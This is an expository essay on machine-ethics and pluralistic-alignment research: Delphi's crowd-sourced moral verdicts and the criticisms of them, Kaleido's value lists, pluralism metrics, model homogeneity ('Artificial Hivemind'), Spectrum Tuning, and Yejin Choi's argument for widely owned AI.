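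Delphi implements only part of Rawls's method. His 1951 paper relied on considered judgements by competent judges, a much higher standard than a crowdworker's quick rule of thumb. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that moral theory must "work from both ends". People should adjust their principles to fit their judgements, but also give up popular judgements that conflict with justice. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that top-down principles are necessary, because a crowd's shared prejudices will otherwise end up in the model.

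To look for such prejudices, the team combined 38 statements of rights, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with 213 identities. This produced 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and the team counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences. The rate was 6.1% for identities based on wealth and class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect how the world is rather than what people think it should be.

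The probe is too easy to reveal much about prejudice, since few people would openly deny that a named group has the right to own property. Delphi's error rate for race on the probe was only 0.6%, yet its mistakes on queries from the public demo included "black people walking towards you at night".

The team used such queries to train a repaired model, Delphi+. They picked 78,131 queries, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers and correct the bad ones. Errors on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, with no real loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank. The researchers chose the topics, but crowdworkers still made the judgements.

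Delphi-Hybrid, which Jiang and colleagues added in 2025, uses explicit rules. It works in four steps:

1. Split an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into its parts, and have GPT-3 reword the whole.
2. Collect Delphi's verdict on each part and each rewording.
3. Use COMET to infer likely causes and effects, and apply rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
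4. Discard verdicts that contradict the others, giving most weight to Delphi's verdicts on the whole event, and let the majority of the rest decide.

Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo and fell by 2 points on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest for such a complex method, but people can see which rule or prediction led to a verdict. The method also loses some of the neutrality that made the bottom-up approach appealing, because somebody has to choose the rules. The team says that using Gert's rules is not an endorsement of them.

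Jiang and colleagues also wanted Delphi to work as a component of other systems. One test used Dynahate, a set of hateful and harmless posts that people wrote over four rounds to fool a detector. After training on 100 posts from the first round, Delphi scored 67.6 out of 100 on the later rounds, compared with 62.3 for Unicorn and 56.1 for plain T5. On the first round it did no better than the other two models. Moral training therefore seems to help mainly with kinds of hate speech that a model hasn't seen.

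### What users of the demo found

AI2 put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). People had sent it more than four million queries by the time of the revised paper. Users quickly found racist and sexist answers, and answers that a few extra words could reverse. Some mistakes were just odd. For example, the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

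The website gained a disclaimer within days, and then three boxes that users had to tick before asking anything. It also changed the introduction to its answers from "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". The magazine Dazed found that a question about committing genocide to make everybody happy now got the answer "It's wrong".

Users who search for failures will find many more than they would in a random sample, so the demo doesn't disprove the 92.8% figure. But the same would be true of any public product, and a model's average accuracy on questions about blenders and phone calls is weak evidence of how it handles questions about genocide. The team implicitly accepted this by testing Delphi-Hybrid on difficult queries.

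### Whose morality Delphi learned

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues disputed the claim that the training judgements were diverse. Where the source datasets reported who the annotators were, most were white and American. The Delphi team had not asked its own workers about their backgrounds or moral views. Combining several datasets doesn't make the judgements diverse if similar people labelled them all.

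Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested which principles Delphi had learned. They rewrote three psychological questionnaires as statements it could judge, wording each item in several ways. Delphi gave more weight to personal autonomy than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that justified harming someone for a greater good. They concluded that this was the morality of "young, liberal, highly-educated Westerners", the group that had probably supplied most of the annotations.

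The pattern is plausible, but weaker than it looks. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire, so the researchers had to rank its values by how firmly it rejected mild opposites of those statements. In one case it rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong. It approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, although it had rejected harm for a greater good. The profile also predicted that Delphi would tolerate disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi called all five such acts wrong.

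Abortion shows the problem with a single verdict more clearly. An early version of the demo answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Either answer leaves out the views of a large share of Americans. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal in all or most.

Jiang and colleagues reply that no model can represent every viewpoint at once. That is true of a model that gives one verdict, but a model could instead report how opinions divide. They largely accept the criticism of the annotators. In 2025 they described the Norm Bank as the work of "primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and Delphi as a predictor of US participants' judgements. Choi's later work on *Value Kaleidoscope* and pluralistic alignment addresses whose values a model should reflect.

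### Description or prescription

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in a revised paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, that a model that issues moral verdicts is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. A moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so producing one reinforces a norm. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. In their example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive.

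Delphi's answers don't meet that standard. "It's wrong" leaves out whose opinion it is and how many people disagree, whereas the survey breaks its results down by country. A disclaimer helps, but the answer itself is still a verdict.

Still, Talat and colleagues go too far in applying the objection to every such model. They accept that *p*(*j* | *s*) could at best match the result of polling the people who supplied the data. A model whose output was an estimate of that poll ("about 70% of these workers would call this wrong") would describe opinion. It would become prescriptive once somebody used it, for example, to decide which posts to delete. As Fraser and colleagues point out, knowing that 70% of annotators approve of an action does not settle what a machine should do. Jiang and colleagues agree that people must make that decision, and say that Delphi should not be a source of moral advice.

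Averaging raises a separate problem. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close to the truth, but Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no such measurable answer. They cite prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe. Jiang and colleagues use almost the same comparison, a jar of marbles, to suggest that aggregated judgements might approach moral truth if it exists, though they take no position on whether it does. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it doesn't remove a shared prejudice. Jiang and colleagues rely on this fact in their own argument for top-down principles.

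They have a better answer to the objection that diverse judgements cannot produce a consistent ethics. Reflective equilibrium starts from conflicting intuitions and works towards consistent principles, so conflicts in the data don't rule out a consistent ethics in principle. But the original Delphi only learns which answer is most likely and has no step for resolving these conflicts.

Talat and colleagues also complain that the Norm Bank mixes morality with other matters, such as whether it is wise to drink soy milk with a soy allergy. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues replied that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. This justifies including etiquette in the data, but not calling a harmless oddity wrong. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 breaches of convention, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad, and it called 11 of them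 wrong. People in an earlier study had given such behaviour an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so Delphi failed at its task of predicting what people think.

Talat and colleagues call such models unsafe "at any accuracy", because they replace public argument with a verdict that nobody has to defend. They would rather build in protections directly, as car makers do with seat belts, which prevent injuries without making moral judgements. The comparison works for narrow hazards, but is less convincing for a chatbot that has to respond to almost any request, or for a hate-speech filter, where someone must decide what counts as hateful. Their point about accountability is harder to answer, because the crowdworkers behind a verdict don't know how a model is using their opinions, and a person affected by the verdict has no one to argue with. Delphi-Hybrid's rules would give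 that person something specific to dispute, but only if a company deploying the system let people see the rules and had someone with the authority to change them.

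## Pluralistic alignment and the case for many AI systems

People disagree about many of the situations Delphi judged, but its one-line verdicts didn't show this. Choi's group then built a model that lists the considerations on each side and leaves the reader to weigh them. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations from the queries people had typed into the Delphi demo and had GPT-4 name the values, rights and duties that bear on each. In their scheme, a value is something people cherish, such as friendship; a right is a claim a person has on others; and a duty is something a person owes to others. GPT-4 also marked whether each consideration supports the action, opposes it or could go either way.

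The resulting 218,000 entries became the training data for Kaleido, a fine-tuned version of Google's Flan-T5. Given a new situation, Kaleido writes 100 candidates, scores each for relevance and drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones. This is its list for "Gambling with my boss":

| Type | Consideration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Professionalism | Opposes |
| Value | Loyalty | Opposes |
| Value | Personal enjoyment | Supports |
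| Value | Financial well-being | Opposes |
| Right | A safe and professional workplace | Opposes |
| Right | Autonomy | Either |
| Duty | Keeping a professional relationship with the boss | Opposes |
| Duty | Upholding company policies | Opposes |

Kaleido's lists can be wrong. It listed the duty to follow traffic laws as opposing "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", even though that would normally mean driving at the speed limit, which is legal.

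Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 situations. The largest version had a win rate of 58% overall, 71% for coverage and 63% for accuracy. Its lists were slightly longer, though, and length clearly influenced the ratings. A smaller version won 69% of the accuracy comparisons when set to write about eleven entries, but only 32% when set to write five. A short list of a model's best candidates should be at least as accurate as a long one, so the workers were probably rewarding length.

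It is also unclear whose values the lists contain. Three checkers unanimously approved 91% of GPT-4's entries, and 613 U.S.-based annotators from varied backgrounds showed no significant differences between groups. But approving a list is easier than noticing what is missing from it. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who called a consideration relevant. The model learned what GPT-4 would list, which is only a rough guide to what people care about.

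Sorensen and colleagues also showed how to turn a list back into a verdict on an action *a*:

V(*a*) = Σ R(*v* | *a*) × V(*v* | *a*)

R is the relevance of each consideration *v*, and V(*v* | *a*) is how far it supports or opposes the action. Users can set the weight of a value they reject to zero. Without training on the Norm Bank, this method matched only 48% of the Norm Bank's judgements of everyday actions, compared with 78% for Delphi. But like Delphi-Hybrid, it shows what produced each verdict. When some considerations supported an action and others opposed it, people were also more likely to find the situation ambiguous or controversial.

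### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect the differing values and views of many people instead of one average or approved answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines this in three ways. Suppose 70% of a population think it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend's feelings, and 30% think it is not.

- An Overton-pluralistic model covers all the reasonable views in one answer. It would explain that many people accept such a lie out of kindness and that others put honesty first. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
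- A steerable model takes on the view that the user requests. Told to answer as someone who puts honesty first, it would call the lie wrong.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over 100 separate conversations, it would accept the lie about 70 times and reject it about 30 times.

Each kind needs its own test. For the Overton model, a researcher can count how many of the reasonable views the answer includes, which here should be two out of two. For the steerable model, the question is whether the answer fits the requested view. For the distributional model, the *Roadmap* uses the Jensen-Shannon distance between the people's answers *p* and the model's answers *q*:

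D(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 when the two sets of proportions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The distance from this population is 0.09 for a model that accepts the lie 60% of the time, 0.41 for one that always accepts it, and 0.70 for one that always rejects it. A test that checked only the most popular answer would give full marks to the model that always accepts the lie.

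Distributional pluralism is useful for piloting a survey, but it is a poor way to give advice. Someone who asks once gets a single flat verdict, as with Delphi, and if opinion is split 70–30, three people in ten get the opposite verdict from everyone else. The approach also has Delphi's deeper problem, since reproducing an opinion accurately doesn't make the opinion right. An Overton answer is better for advice, although it can make a 70–30 split look even. The *Roadmap* suggests stating how much support each view has, which would fix this if models could do it reliably.

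The hardest part is deciding which views are reasonable. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". By the second test, the prejudice against Roma people that Delphi's critics cited would qualify as reasonable in parts of Europe. Sorensen and colleagues therefore allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, but then the developer decides what to exclude. Polling can also exclude too much. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, abolition might have fallen below the threshold. Steerable models raise the same problem, because somebody has to decide which views a user may request. Under these definitions someone still has to make these choices, but they must state a threshold or a list of exclusions that other people can challenge.

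For cases where a majority would override everyone else, the *Roadmap* describes a "jury" whose members each rate an answer. A formula then combines the *n* ratings *j*ᵢ:

*w*_α = ((1/*n*) Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose seven jurors score a plain "yes, lie" 9 out of 10 and three score it 1, while all ten score a two-sided answer 6. When α = 0, the formula is the ordinary average and the plain answer wins, 6.6 to 6. When α = 1, it is the geometric mean and the two-sided answer wins, 6 to about 4.7. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score any juror gave. This protects minorities but lets a single fanatic veto an answer, so choosing α is a moral judgement.

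### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training is the training after the first pass over general text, and it makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developers prefer. The *Roadmap* argues that it can reduce distributional pluralism, and the example of the lie shows why. If 70% of the relevant text accepts the lie and the model accepts it with probability *q*, its average error in the first stage is:

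−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so the training rewards a model for matching the split. Much post-training instead rewards answers that human raters prefer. The average reward is then *q* × *r*(yes) + (1 − *q*) × *r*(no). If raters score "yes" even slightly higher, the model earns the most reward by always answering "yes". Developers usually limit this effect by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

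Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. The distance between the models' answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality test, GPT-3's distance fell, though the researchers weren't sure that its two versions were a true before-and-after pair.

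Some of the variety may now appear within individual answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer conversational answers typically include several perspectives. A multiple-choice test can't detect this. The argument works well for questions of opinion but less well for creative requests, because a user who asks for a slogan wants only one.

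### Similar answers from different models

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time to a request that has many good answers. To measure it, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times per model, and presented detailed results for 25 of the models. An embedding model turned each response into a vector, or list of numbers, and the team compared these by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

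Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both wrote phrases about an iPhone case that began "Elevate your iPhone with our".

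Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. They compared these with the scores of reward models, which developers use in post-training as a substitute for human raters. Agreement was weaker for answers that people rated about equally and for those they disagreed about. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the range of scores is narrow. Still, when a reward model ranks one of several equally good answers first, training rewards the model for repeating that answer.

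The main challenge came from other Stanford researchers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) first objected to the comparison Jiang and colleagues had made with responses to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

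Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the paper's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled responses that the original team had shared with them, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. This corrects the paper's description but does little to suggest that the models' responses are more varied.

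Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, and a group of people might also overuse it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. Without that baseline, the evidence shows that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that they are less varied than their users. The problem persists in newer models. Fifteen models, including several from 2025 and 2026, had an average similarity of 0.805 on Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor requests.

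The two teams also differ on the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the request, for example by telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, increased the measured variety. Among answers that could be classified, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that such methods are part of the solution but argues that training should preserve variety by default, so that users don't have to ask for it.

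### Training a model for variety

Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is such a training method. It uses over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, all with many valid outputs, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form and random draws from a set of numbers. Each training example has a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. The model has to predict every output and, as with COMET, only errors on the outputs count.

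The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. The later outputs train it to adjust to earlier ones, such as previous answers from the person it is imitating. To make it rely on these examples, the team leaves out the description a fifth of the time. They start from the base model, which has had no post-training, and go through the data only once to avoid memorisation.

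The team tested three models on 22 tasks with many correct answers, drawing 100 responses for each task. They also compared the models' answers with those in international opinion surveys, using the Jensen-Shannon measure without the square root, so lower is better:

| Model | Distinct valid answers: chat version | Distinct valid answers: Spectrum Tuning | Survey mismatch: base | Survey mismatch: chat version | Survey mismatch: Spectrum Tuning |
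|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5–6 | 40.5 | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5–6 | 32.2 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 37.4 | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The chat versions matched the target distribution less closely than the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets. This strengthens the *Roadmap*'s earlier evidence. The chat versions were also harder to steer with examples. On tasks such as predicting a particular person's answers, ordinary post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

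Spectrum Tuning improves on the base models mostly by making their answers more useful. Base models already give varied answers, but without examples fewer than 20% of those answers were valid, compared with over 60% after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning matched distributions better than the base models in ten of the 21 comparisons and tied with them in ten.

The tuned models generally did worse than the chat versions on standard tests with one right answer, and they often failed to follow precise instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that steerability and ordinary competence may conflict so deeply that people will need different models for different jobs. They also ask whether companies can offer models this steerable while keeping safety limits. The question is serious because a model that can be steered toward almost any person's views can also be steered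 toward a violent extremist's.

### From many values to many AI systems

Choi's public case goes further than her technical papers, calling for many AI systems built and owned by many different people, as well as models that can represent many views. The World Economic Forum's profile of her lists both smaller models and pluralistic alignment among her research aims. In her January 2026 interview with TWIML AI, she discussed the risk that models giving similar answers poses to human creativity and knowledge. Choi took the argument about ownership to the UN Security Council in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (2025). UN News (2025) reports her view that progress in AI is too concentrated, and Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi’s Briefing to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) summarises her appeal for AI that is accessible as well as powerful.

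When their company, Noeri, launched in November 2026, she and Carlos Guestrin restated the case in "The Plural of Intelligence". They imagine AI in countless forms, built and owned by the people who know their own problems best, and contrast this with a single superintelligence "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots". Noeri pursues the first vision by helping companies build specialised AI from their own data. It says these systems learn from failures and corrections, make their own tools and train their own models. Its backers include NVIDIA, Cisco and Snowflake.

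Choi objected to concentrated ownership in 2023, so she didn't invent the argument to sell a product, but she now has a financial interest in it. The performance claims come from Noeri, which says it measures quality and cost on each customer's work instead of on public benchmarks. This makes sense for the customer, but outsiders can't easily check the results.

Having many systems doesn't guarantee many perspectives. *Artificial Hivemind* warns that a group of models may add little variety if they share training data and methods. A thousand companies that adapt the same few open models could therefore reproduce the same blind spots. Their systems would also reflect what each company wants, which may differ from what its workers or customers value. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that general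 AI may arrive as societies of agents. One company could run an entire society, so many systems could still have a single owner.

Representing many values may not require many models. Choi co-developed Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on smaller models of particular communities. But *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, found that prompting a single model covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives by itself. The argument for many owners therefore has to rest mainly on power and local knowledge, where it is stronger. A hospital that controls its own system can correct it without waiting for a distant supplier, and if systems have many owners, no single company can change them all at once.

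Spreading powerful AI widely could also make misuse harder to contain. According to the United Nations summary of the same Security Council meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for more research on safe AI and substantial government oversight and control. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that concentrated power is the greater danger and that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to AI. This is plausible for software, where a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and fix it first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying a set of instructions. Developers also can't recall a model once anyone can download it, or stop people from removing its safeguards.

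Choi's proposal is easiest to defend for specialised systems, such as one that processes a single company's insurance claims. Such a system adds little risk if its abilities are narrow. But if it is a powerful general model with some extra training, it may still be able to do everything the original model could, and its owner would need to control access to it as carefully as the original developer does.
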